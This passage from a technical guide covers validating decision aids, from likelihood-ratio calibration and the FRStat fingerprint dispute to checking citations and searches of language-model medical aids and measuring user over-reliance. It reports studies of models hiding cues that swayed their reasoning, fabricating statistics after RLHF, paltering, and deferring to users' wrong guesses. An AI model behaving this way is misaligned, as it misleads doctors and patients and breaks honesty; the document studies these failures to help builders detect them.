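Suppose 60% of photographs of cancerous moles include a ruler, compared with 20% of photographs of harmless ones, which gives the ruler a likelihood ratio of 3. If the model predicts cancer for every photograph with a ruler, none of the photographs it classes as harmless will contain one, and a chart based on its predictions will give the ruler an infinite ratio. An aid that presents its weights as evidence has to estimate them from the actual diagnoses rather than the model's predictions.

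### Accidental cues, missing features and unfamiliar cases

The ruler is an accidental cue that is informative in a clinic where doctors measure only the moles that worry them. A random split of that clinic's photographs will put rulers in both the training and the test data, so the ratio of 3 will pass every check. In a clinic that photographs all moles beside a ruler, the true ratio is 1, but the aid will still display 3.

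The builder can find the fault by keeping all of one clinic's cases out of training and then testing the aid on them. If only one clinic's data are available, the builder can compare error rates on images with and without the ruler, or crop the ruler out and see whether the prediction changes. The last two checks work only if someone already suspects the ruler.

A calibration check can miss errors caused by a missing feature because it averages over many cases. Suppose an aid gives "medium" a probability of 89% for each of 900 houses, of which 800 are medium-priced. The calibration is nearly perfect. But the aid does not use floor area, and 100 of the houses are unusually large. Only 30 of these are medium-priced, compared with 770 of the other 800. The aid therefore understates the probability of "medium" for most houses and greatly overstates it for the large ones. The builder can discover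 this only by recording floor area in the test data, even though the model does not use it.

Cases unlike the training data can produce absurdly strong evidence. For a model that uses bell curves, as the house-price model does, the appendix to the paper by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gives the weight of each feature. For a value *x*, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* under each of two options, it is

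$$\frac{(x-\mu_{h'})^2}{2\sigma_{h'}^2} - \frac{(x-\mu_h)^2}{2\sigma_h^2} + \ln\frac{\sigma_{h'}}{\sigma_h}$$

Suppose medium-priced houses have an average age of 40 years with a standard deviation of 20, and high-priced houses have an average age of 10 with a standard deviation of 10. If the model fits a normal curve to each group, the age of a 110-year-old restored mansion gives a weight (the natural log of the likelihood ratio) of 43 in favour of "medium" over "high". This one feature therefore contributes a likelihood ratio of more than a billion billion. The training data may include no houses of that age, so the figure comes from the shape of the curves and not from any sales.

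Such cases are too rare to affect average test results, so the builder has to examine them separately. One warning sign is an observation that is improbable under every option. The mansion's age, for example, is 3.5 standard deviations from the average for medium-priced houses and 10 from the average for high-priced ones. The aid could display a message that the house resembles none of its examples, instead of a ratio.

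### Validation methods from forensic science

Forensic scientists have a similar problem when they tell a court how strongly a fingerprint or a voice recording points to a suspect. To check their methods, they calculate likelihood ratios for pairs of samples whose sources they know. The same procedure works for a decision aid, with "the option is true" in place of "the samples have the same source".

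In a test on 100 high-priced houses and 100 others, the aid that counts one rating three times would display a ratio of 27 in favour of "high" for 75 of the high-priced houses and 25 of the others. It would display 1/27 for the remaining 100 houses.

The builder first checks how often the evidence is misleading and how strong it is when it misleads. Here, 25% of the houses that are not high-priced have evidence of 27 to 1 for "high". If the ratios were correct, at most 1 in 27 of these houses, or 3.7%, would have evidence that strong, apart from sampling error, so the aid clearly overstates its evidence.

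A Tippett plot shows the same information for every threshold. It has one curve for true options and one for false options. The horizontal axis is the likelihood ratio, and the height of each curve is the share of cases with at least that ratio. If the curves are well separated, the aid distinguishes true options from false ones well. If the curve for false options stretches far to the right, the aid sometimes produces very strong misleading evidence. A builder can add the line 1/*k* to the plot to check that the curve for false options stays below it, as it should.

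The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or *C*llr, reduces the results to one number. If *N*₁ test cases have the option true and *N*₀ have it false,

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{\text{true}} \log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{\text{false}} \log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right]$$

where *LR* is the ratio displayed in favour of the option. The penalty is small when the evidence points the right way and grows with the strength of misleading evidence. Perfect evidence scores 0. An aid that always displays a ratio of 1, and so provides no evidence, scores 1. The triple-counting aid scores 1.24, so by this measure users would be better off without its evidence.

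Recalibration replaces each displayed ratio with the one the data support. The aid displayed 27 for 75% of the high-priced houses and 25% of the others, so the corrected ratio is 3, and 1/27 becomes 1/3. Correcting the exaggeration lowers the loss by 0.43, to 0.81, and the remaining loss is due to the weakness of the evidence.

Real aids display many different ratios, so builders usually fit a curve that converts each displayed ratio to a corrected one. A simple version multiplies the logarithm of every ratio by a constant, in this case one third, and may also add a second constant. The builder needs one set of cases to fit the curve and another to check it.

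Very large ratios need a cap because a finite test cannot confirm them. If an option is false in *N* independent test cases and none of them reaches a given ratio, the true rate at which false options reach it could still be as high as about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. Even if every case in which the option is true reaches that ratio, the test supports a value of only about *N*/3. A hundred cases in which the option is false therefore justify a cap of about 33, and displaying a ratio of 1,000 would require about 3,000 cases. This rule is cautious. A builder with good reason to trust the model's assumptions might allow higher ratios, but the extra strength would then depend on those assumptions.

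### The dispute over FRStat

The US Defense Forensic Science Center developed a fingerprint program called FRStat. Once an examiner believes that two prints match, they mark between 5 and 15 corresponding features, and the program calculates a similarity score. It then takes the probability that two prints from the same finger would score lower, divides it by the probability that two prints from different people would score higher, and reports the result.

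The laboratory's reports from 2017 stated how many times more probable the observed correspondence was if the prints had the same source than if they had different sources. Neumann objected in *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019) that this describes a likelihood ratio, which FRStat does not calculate. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed score is in each case. FRStat compares the areas in the tails of the two score distributions, so it includes scores that nobody observed.

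The ratio of the tails can differ greatly from the likelihood ratio. Suppose scores for different people have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for the same finger have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. At a score of 4, the ratio of the tails is about 16,000, but the likelihood ratio is about 1,500. At a score of 1.33, the tails are equal, which suggests that the evidence is neutral, but the likelihood ratio is 0.5, which favours different people. In his simulations, Neumann found that FRStat's number generally overstated the evidence. In *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities*, Kager and Meester (2024) likewise found that p-values, which are tail probabilities, scale very differently from likelihood ratios in coin-tossing problems.

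Neumann also objects that a similarity score ignores rarity. His example is a bloodstain that matches a suspect's blood type. Two unrelated Americans have the same ABO type about 38% of the time, so a match has a ratio of 2.6. But the ratio is only 2.3 if the shared type is O, which 44% of people have, and 25 if it is AB, which 4% have. The general figure therefore overstates the evidence when the shared type is common and understates it when the type is rare.

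His remaining criticisms concern the curves that FRStat fits to its stored scores. For pairs from different people with 15 marked features, the curve predicts that 0.073% of scores will exceed zero, which is between one and two of the 2,000 scores used to build it. In fact, 5 did (0.25%). Neumann also reports a much larger discrepancy, 35 out of 2,694, after adding pairs from the developers' later tests, some of which the developers had selected for similarity. The smaller discrepancy is safer to rely on, because Neumann concedes that combining these sets is questionable, and 24 of the 35 come from a set for which the developers' table lists no ratio above 1, which is hard to reconcile with scores that high.

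The developers checked their curves with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed cumulative shares. This gap usually falls in the middle of the distribution, so the test can miss errors in the tails, where FRStat gets its strongest evidence. Neumann repeated the check with the Anderson–Darling test, which gives the tails more weight, and found the poor fit. Anyone building a model that displays extreme ratios should test its fit in the tails directly.

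Swofford, who led FRStat's development, reports its error rates on prints from different people in his thesis, *Development and Implementation of Computational Algorithms in Forensic Fingermark Examination* (2022). The researchers paired some prints at random and others with the most similar print from a different person in a database of about 100 million, using either the core (the centre of the pattern) or the delta (a triangular area where ridges diverge).

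| How the researchers chose the wrong print | 11 features, ratio above 1 | 11 features, ratio above 100 | 15 features, ratio above 1 | 15 features, ratio above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Closest in database, core | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Closest in database, delta | 19.8% | 17.7% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The results for random pairs, which Neumann calls surprisingly poor, are compatible with the 1/*k* bound, under which a correct ratio can exceed 100 for up to 1% of such pairs. The delta results are far worse. In his extended version of the data, 6 of the 100 pairs with 15 features had ratios above 10,000. If a suspect came from a similar database search, and if every genuine match also scored above 10,000, a displayed ratio above 10,000 would support a ratio of only about 1/0.06, or 17. This figure is rough because it is based on only six errors.

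Swofford describes the delta results as a worst case and says FRStat was meant to measure how common a score is in the wider population. He also argues that examiners use it only after a visual comparison, which should eliminate many wrong prints, although he knows of no public data that show how many. This answers the concern about the overall number of false matches, but it does not make the ratio more reliable for the wrong prints that get past the examiner, since these are likely to be the most similar ones. The random pairs are a poor guide to that group, and nobody has measured the correct ratio for it.

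He also calls the ratios conservative, partly because the developers biased the scores for different people upwards and those for the same person downwards. The upward bias lowers the ratio, but the downward bias raises it by increasing the share of same-finger pairs that score below the observed value, which FRStat puts in the numerator. This increase is small at high scores, where the share is already close to 1.

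The small amount of data is another weakness. By the *N*/3 rule, 2,000 independent scores would support a ratio of about 670, but according to Neumann the 2,000 scores came from only about 100 pairs of prints. Ratios above 10,000 therefore depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

Texas prosecutors hired Swofford to apply FRStat to a print in the case of Areli Escobar, who was challenging his conviction and death sentence. Neumann testified for Escobar in 2019. The trial court upheld the fingerprint evidence in 2020 without ruling on FRStat specifically. By then, Swofford, Zemp and colleagues had published a reply to Neumann, *Letter to the Editors regarding Neumann, C. 'Defence against the modern arts'* (2020). According to Swofford's thesis, they cautioned that the wording of a report and the validity of the statistical method are separate matters.

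Swofford accepts the criticism of the wording. The original validation study included a warning that the ratio was not a true likelihood ratio, but he now recommends putting that warning in the examination report, where the people who use the ratio will see it. This concession is useful, but the fit of the tails is still in dispute. Neumann would also have the report include the risk of a false identification alongside the ratio.

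### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration makes stated strengths match average results, but it cannot separate two cases that the aid scores identically. In the house example, the same 25 of the 100 houses that were not high-priced have evidence for "high" before and after the correction. The evidence is now 3 to 1 instead of 27 to 1, which should make users more cautious, but it still favors the wrong option. Where the features are more informative, the aid will still show strong evidence for some wrong options, however well the builder recalibrates it.

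The correction also applies only to cases like those used to make it. A curve fitted at a clinic that measures only worrying moles will be wrong at a clinic that measures every mole. Similarly, an aid that examiners use only for close matches needs to be tested on close matches.

Finally, the builder has to correct the chart as well as the stated probability. If the aid lowers the probability from 96% to 75% but still shows three bars with a ratio of 3 each, a user who adds up the bars will get 96% again. Multiplying each bar's weight by one third makes the chart match the corrected probability.

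## Checking evidence that a language model retrieves or writes

The house-price aid always charted the same six features, so users could see the ones that counted against its answer. An aid built on a language model (a program that generates text by predicting likely continuations) has far more freedom in what it shows. Many such aids use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool finds passages and the model writes an answer that cites them. The model sets the search terms, picks the passages and words the summary, and the user usually sees only the result. Recalibration doesn't help either, because a paragraph with citations has no likelihood ratio to correct.

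In an invented case, a woman who has taken the blood-pressure drug ramipril for two years develops a dry cough that is worse at night and after she runs. The cause is asthma. Her doctor enters her drug history and symptoms and adds, "I think it's the ramipril. Can you check?"

1. The model settles on ramipril, which is a well-known cause of dry cough and the doctor's own suggestion.
2. It searches for "ramipril dry cough", a query that already contains the answer.
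3. The search tool returns passages that match those words. All of them discuss cough in people who take ramipril or similar drugs, and none mentions asthma.
4. The model quotes the two clearest passages. One explains that these drugs often cause a dry cough, and the other that the cough goes away when patients stop taking them.
5. It writes a smooth paragraph that concludes the cough is "typical of ramipril". The paragraph leaves out the running and the bad nights, and gives no sign that the model never searched for asthma.

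Both passages are accurate, but they would be just as accurate if the doctor had asked about a patient whose cough had another cause. They help establish how common ramipril coughs are, which affects the prior odds. As evidence about this patient, they have a likelihood ratio of 1. The doctor's question included details that distinguish asthma from a ramipril cough, but the aid left them out.

### Answers that come before their reasons

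A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues biased the questions they gave to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, such as by reordering the answer options. The models often picked the option that the bias favoured. When that option was wrong, they still wrote detailed reasoning to defend it and never mentioned the reordering.

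Those models date from 2023. Newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate reasoning at length before they answer, do somewhat better. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chua and Evans, who planted cues such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Reasoning models acknowledged the cue's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. But *Biases in the Blind Spot* found no such advantage when it compared two models on more realistic influences, such as demographic details.

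The user may not see the trace anyway. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged a hint in 93% of its thinking traces and in none of its final answers. For Step-3.5-Flash, the rates were 98% of traces and 3% of answers. These rates are rough because they come from keyword matching, but the gap is very large. A builder who wants to know whether the doctor's guess decided the ramipril answer should therefore read the trace, but a trace that doesn't mention the guess doesn't prove that the guess played no part.

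*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source the model also relied on. A citation is post-rationalised if the model produces an answer from its training and then attaches whichever passage seems to match. Wallat and colleagues estimated that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised.

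Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls. They gave a model a question and five passages, and noted which passage it cited for each sentence of its answer. Then they added four words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker, citing an article about Ledger. After they added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

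The citation moved to the altered passage 9% to 15% of the time on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% of the time on a set based on other web pages. Without the controls, a raw count can be badly misleading. In another version of the test, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, but it had already cited that passage elsewhere in the answer before the passage was altered.

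Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. It measures how easily a few matching words can prompt a citation, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. The more useful finding for builders is that three search agents trained to give correct answers were no more faithful than the base model they shared. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

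A post-rationalised citation can still be correct, and a doctor who reads the passage can judge it on its merits. But if the aid searched for a passage that agreed with its answer, finding one is only weak confirmation that the answer is right.

### Searches that presuppose the answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, traced the effect of a user's wrong suggestion from the model's search query to its final answer. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that models could not answer from memory. The collections contained equal numbers of documents supporting a right and a wrong answer. In one condition, the user only asked the question. In another, the user also said they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked the model to check.

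The suggestion made six of the nine models compared less accurate. The table gives the differences between the two conditions in percentage points.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in searches that found contrary evidence | Drop in cases where the model opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
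| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed because their searches no longer found the contrary documents. Qwen3-Next usually found them but often didn't open them. The other three models that lost accuracy generally did open them. MiniMax M2.5, for instance, accepted the user's suggestion in about 45% of the cases where it had opened a document contradicting it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

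The setting exaggerates some of this because the documents were about 17 words long and the search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name brought up documents containing it too. It is also unclear whether the models were seeking confirmation or deferring to the user, which would be reasonable if users were usually right. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) removes the user's opinion by having models generate their own hypotheses and choose tests for them. In that setting, confirmation bias affects which tests a model chooses, not how it interprets the results.

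The order of the search results also mattered. When Xiao and Yu put the document for the wrong answer first instead of second, nine of the ten models they tested adopted that answer more often, by between 8 and 66 percentage points. When they gave the models the full text of all the evidence at once, they detected an effect in only one model. That comparison changes more than the order, but it suggests that an aid that reads everything it finds is less affected by how its search tool ranks results.

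Commercial products have shown the same weakness with real medical questions. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, tested Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity on 13 diagnoses that most medical literature describes as controversial. Both services always mentioned the controversy when the search was for the name of the condition. When the search was for its symptoms, which presupposes that the condition exists, Google's service mentioned the controversy 56% of the time and Perplexity 69%.

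They also asked why each of 28 medical procedures was safe, and then why it was dangerous. The answers to the two questions cited very different web pages. Of all the pages cited for either question, an average of 16% were cited for both on Google and 31% on Perplexity. By this measure, two lists of ten pages with three in common would overlap by 18%. Even when both answers cited the same page, they used different parts of it. The services have probably changed since, but anyone can repeat this test in a few minutes.

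### Training that rewards convincing answers

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that is only convincing, training could make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training made models' wrong answers more convincing. The models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, and people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41%. In a second task, involving computer programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented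 statistics and quoted the story selectively. They also contradicted themselves less often, which made their errors harder to spot because contradictions had been one of the best clues that an answer was wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code and found serious flaws, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model, which stood in for human raters during training, never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the researchers fixed these problems and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the original settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

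This removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. The study is still a good demonstration of how to cause the problem by accident. A builder who asks doctors to rate an aid's answers without showing them the sources is doing something similar, because the doctors can only reward answers that sound right.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but in a marketplace test it also increased unverified claims and paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that training models only to change people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. The most effective remedy combined a stronger starting model, explicit guidance on how to persuade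 and a reward that also depended on the model's methods of persuasion. It made the models both more persuasive and better behaved.

Evidence for a wrong answer can be convincing without being fabricated. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) trained programs to pick the sentence from a passage that would best support an assigned answer, right or wrong. People then saw the question, four possible answers and that one sentence. Compared with seeing no sentence, this raised how often they chose the assigned answer from 15.8% to 31.1% when it was wrong, and from 52.5% to 74.6% when it was right.

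The sentence therefore helped people who received it for a right answer and harmed those who received it for a wrong one. It also made people's agreement with an answer weaker evidence that the answer was right, even though every sentence was a genuine quotation. Without a sentence, people were 3.3 times as likely to choose an answer if it was right as if it was wrong, compared with 2.4 times with the sentence. If each of the four answers is equally likely to be right, 53% of the people who choose a particular answer without help are correct, but only 44% of those who choose it after seeing the best sentence for it.

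### Four faults in a citation

A citation can mislead in four ways, and each needs a different check.

| Fault | Example in the ramipril case | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | An invented article on ramipril and cough | Look up the source |
| The source does not make the claim | An article about ramipril doses that never mentions cough | Read the cited passage |
| The source makes the claim about a different case | A study of coughs that began within days of the first dose | Compare its patients with this one |
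| Stronger contrary sources are missing | An accurate drug leaflet, without the guidance on coughs that are worse at night | Search for the other options |

Sources that don't exist are the easiest to deal with. Wallat and colleagues note that they were common in early chatbots without a search tool and are relatively easy to spot. If the aid numbers the passages it retrieves, a program can reject any citation that isn't on the list. The program should also search the cited source for the exact words of each quotation, because a model can attribute an invented sentence to a real document.

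Sources that don't support the claim are harder to catch and may be very common. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to judge the citations of a dermatology aid called CORA. The physicians rated only 60.6% of the individual sources as supporting its answer, even though CORA searched just guidelines and a textbook for these questions and the display highlighted the relevant sentences.

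Some of the rejected sources were probably accurate statements about the wrong case. The physicians could answer only "supports" or "does not support", so the figure does not separate these sources from the others they rejected. Wong and colleagues give examples from search engines. Some searches about trans men returned information about trans patients assigned male at birth. A search for the most common cancers among millennials returned the cancers that are more common in that generation than in others, which are not necessarily the ones millennials get most often. In both examples, an answer could agree with its source and still be wrong for the person asking.

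Of the four faults, only omission leaves the citation itself correct. When Wong and colleagues asked about the complications of medical procedures, only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's included figures on how often complications occur. Only 6% and 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits, even when the sources emphasised them. Without this information, a list of accurate, well-sourced complications can make a safe operation look dangerous.

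The CORA results also show how much a good citation is worth. For 192 questions, at least two of three physicians had to agree that an answer had a supporting citation. CORA was right in 92.9% of the cases with such a citation and 65.8% of those without one. These percentages imply the following counts:

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supporting citation | 143 | 11 |
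| No supporting citation | 25 | 13 |

Physicians accepted a citation as support for 11 of the 24 wrong answers and 85% of the right ones. A supporting citation therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, far below the 8 that counts as fairly strong evidence. The lack of any supporting citation is more informative, since it divides the odds that the answer is right by about 3.6. Both ratios are rough because there were few wrong answers, but they suggest that citations are more useful for rejecting wrong answers than for confirming right ones.

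A source can be accurate, relevant and correctly quoted and still raise the probability of a false option. Chanda and colleagues' argument that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer therefore seems too strong, although the physicians may have misread some of the 11 citations. Perfect citations would remove the first three faults, but they could still favor a false option.

### Searching for every option

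The most direct way to find missing evidence is to search for every option with the same effort. In the ramipril case, the program would run the same query for each possible cause ("ramipril dry cough", "asthma dry cough", "acid reflux dry cough") and retrieve and open the same number of passages for each. It should also run a query that names the symptoms without a diagnosis, such as "dry cough worse at night and after exercise", to find causes that nobody put on the list.

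Perez and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. When people saw the sentences selected to support each possible answer, they could answer accurately after reading only about 20% of the passage. The same selection method misled people when they saw only the sentences chosen for one wrong answer.

Searching equally hard for evidence on each option does not make the results directly comparable. A common condition has more literature than a rare one, so the number of passages found depends more on what researchers publish than on the patient. All the options may also look well supported, because the aid keeps the best of many passages for each. The aid therefore needs to use the passages to compare how often the patient's symptoms occur under each option. For example, it could compare how often a cough is worse after exercise when the cause is asthma with how often it is when the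 cause is ramipril.

Telling the model to look for contrary evidence is less reliable than having ordinary software run the searches. Xiao and Yu gave models a user's wrong suggestion, then told them to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 23 percentage points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5, but MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened contrary documents 7 points more often. An instruction to read at least one source for each answer made almost no difference to Qwen3-Next. These trials were exploratory, but they give builders good reason to use software for the searches and to measure accuracy instead of assuming that more reading will improve it.

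The aid should also keep a log of every query, every passage returned, every passage the model opened and every passage it cited. CORA retrieved 50 candidates in each search, passed the best 10 to the model and showed physicians no more than five. Someone who sees only those five citations can't tell whether the other candidates agreed, but can check in the log. The log also helps locate the cause of a failure. If the log for the ramipril case contains no query about asthma, the builder needs to fix the search, but a better search won't help if the model opened a good passage about asthma and didn't use it.

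### Automatic support checkers

Researchers commonly use natural language inference to check citations. A second model is given the cited passage and the claim, and classifies whether the passage implies the claim. This can catch citations that don't support the aid's claim, provided that the claim includes the relevant details about the patient. For example, "the cough is typical of ramipril" might pass, but "a cough that is worse after running, in a patient who has taken ramipril for two years, is typical of ramipril" should fail.

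A checker can approve a citation that doesn't support its claim or reject one that does. The builder should measure how often each error occurs by comparing the checker's decisions with expert ratings of the aid's own citations. Suppose 61 of every 100 citations support their claims, close to CORA's figure, and a checker approves 90% of these and 20% of the rest. It will approve about 55 good citations and 8 bad ones, so roughly one in eight approved citations will be bad.

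Checking is less reliable if the aid replaces each rejected citation with another until the checker approves one, because an unsupported claim then has several chances to pass. If the checker has a 20% chance of mistakenly approving each citation, and its errors are independent, the claim has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. The aid should limit the number of attempts, record them and withdraw the claim if none succeeds.

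Detectors that look inside the model can also fail. Wen and colleagues tested one that had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at spotting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on faulty programs from their own RLHF model, which nobody had trained to mislead. Results on planted mistakes may not carry over, so builders should test any checker on mistakes the aid actually makes.

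Even an error-free checker would approve both passages in the ramipril case, because it tests one claim against one source and cannot detect that the aid should have looked for something else.

### Looking for the opposing case

A second system can examine the evidence without having to justify the first system's answer. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that identifies words that agree or conflict across two or more passages and uses them to explain why the model is uncertain. People rated its explanations as more helpful than those from an ordinary prompt. But the best-performing model mentioned only 44% of the agreements and conflicts that CLUE had listed for it to include, and 20% of those it mentioned were not on the list. Builders should therefore display the conflicting passages beside any summary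 of them.

CLUE also works only with the passages it receives. In the ramipril case those passages all agree, so CLUE would find no conflict. The second system has to run its own searches, preferably with a different search tool. It also has to finish before it sees the first system's answer. If both systems use the same model and the same sources, they may well miss the same things.

Asking a second system to argue against the decision aid carries a risk. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that model persuaders raised people's accuracy more than human persuaders did when they argued for right answers, and lowered it more when they argued for wrong ones. If the aid is usually right, the second system will usually be arguing for a wrong answer, and may do so persuasively. It should be asked to report what it finds, even if that is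 nothing, rather than to win the argument.

Finally, the builder can test whether the aid would have produced an equally strong case for the opposite answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) provides a simple design with three versions of each health question: one neutral, one from a user who leans towards the right answer and one from a user who leans towards the wrong one. In the ramipril case, one doctor would suspect the drug, another would suspect asthma and a third would express no opinion. Each version needs a fresh session so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

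If the aid's conclusion changes with the doctor's opinion, the aid is selecting citations to fit that opinion. Models can also contradict themselves when nobody expresses an opinion. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) reports that in 2025 Arcuschin and colleagues found models giving logically contradictory justifications in answers to ordinary questions because the models tended to favour "yes" or "no".

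A stable conclusion is not enough to pass, because the aid could be wrong every time. The builder should also have the aid argue for each answer in turn, on cases with known outcomes. Experts who don't know which answers are right should then rate the arguments. If 80% of the arguments for right answers seem strong, and 60% of those for wrong answers do too, a strong argument from this aid has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, however good its citations are.

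## Measuring whether users adopt the wrong option

Experts' ratings show how convincing an aid's arguments are, but to learn how many users will give up a right answer because of them, a builder has to test the aid on people who make decisions with it. The usual summary of such a test, average accuracy with and without the aid, can hide how many users switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

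In a hypothetical test, doctors choose between two diagnoses in 200 cases, first alone and then with an aid that is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40.

| Aid's advice | First answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The doctors' overall accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, but in the 40 cases where the aid is wrong, it falls from 75% to 30%. The average improves because the aid is right four times as often as it is wrong, so it corrects 30 answers and makes 18 correct answers wrong. An update that made the aid right more often could raise the average again, even if the aid's remaining errors became more persuasive.

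A new display can increase appropriate reliance overall without helping people reject wrong advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

### Running the test

For each case, the user records an answer without help, sees the aid's display, and then records a final answer. It's worth asking for a confidence rating with each answer.

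Studies need to record the user's answer before they see the aid, because people often agree with an aid for reasons of their own. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that without this first answer, nobody can tell whether a wrong aid persuaded the user or the user would have made the same mistake alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found that 20 collected answers both before and after the advice. Also, 20 of the 22 tested novices, so anyone building an aid for professionals will find few comparable results.

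People who commit to an answer before seeing advice may cling to it, so the test may understate how often real users follow advice they see immediately. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead separated the two answers by two weeks. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without an aid and then with one. But people's answers drift over two weeks even without advice. With either design, a control group that answers twice without the aid would show how many answers change anyway.

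The test also needs enough cases in which the aid is wrong and its evidence looks strong. A test with only weakly supported errors will make users look more discerning than they are. Experts who aren't taking part should judge how strong the evidence looks. The errors should preferably be ones the aid has actually made. Participants shouldn't learn during the test which advice was wrong, since that would teach them when to be suspicious.

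This design suits an aid that gives one piece of advice per case. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that it fits conversations with language models poorly, because the model's influence builds up over many turns and a user may accept its argument but reject its conclusion. For a diagnosis, the builder can still record the user's answer before and after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest tracking whether users open the sources and what follow-up questions they ask.

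### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest measures are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. For the invented test,

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice followed}}{\text{wrong advice given}} = \frac{18+10}{40} = 70\%$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{right advice given}} = \frac{20}{160} = 12.5\%$$

Ten of the 28 decisions that count as over-reliance were already wrong before the doctor saw the aid. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of both their rates. Relative AI reliance covers only users who were initially wrong and received correct advice, and relative self-reliance covers only users who were initially right and received wrong advice.

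$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{wrong first answers followed by right advice}} = \frac{30}{50} = 60\%$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{right first answers followed by wrong advice}} = \frac{12}{30} = 40\%$$

This section calls them the adoption rate and the retention rate. Both would ideally be 100%. A builder should report them separately because a design can raise one and lower the other, as example-based explanations did in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

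The measured rate of harm depends heavily on the denominator, so figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same one. The 18 spoiled answers are 9% of all decisions, 45% of those with wrong advice and 60% of those in which wrong advice could have done damage. Rosbach and colleagues report that wrong advice overturned correct assessments at a rate of about 7%, and they cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%.

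When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

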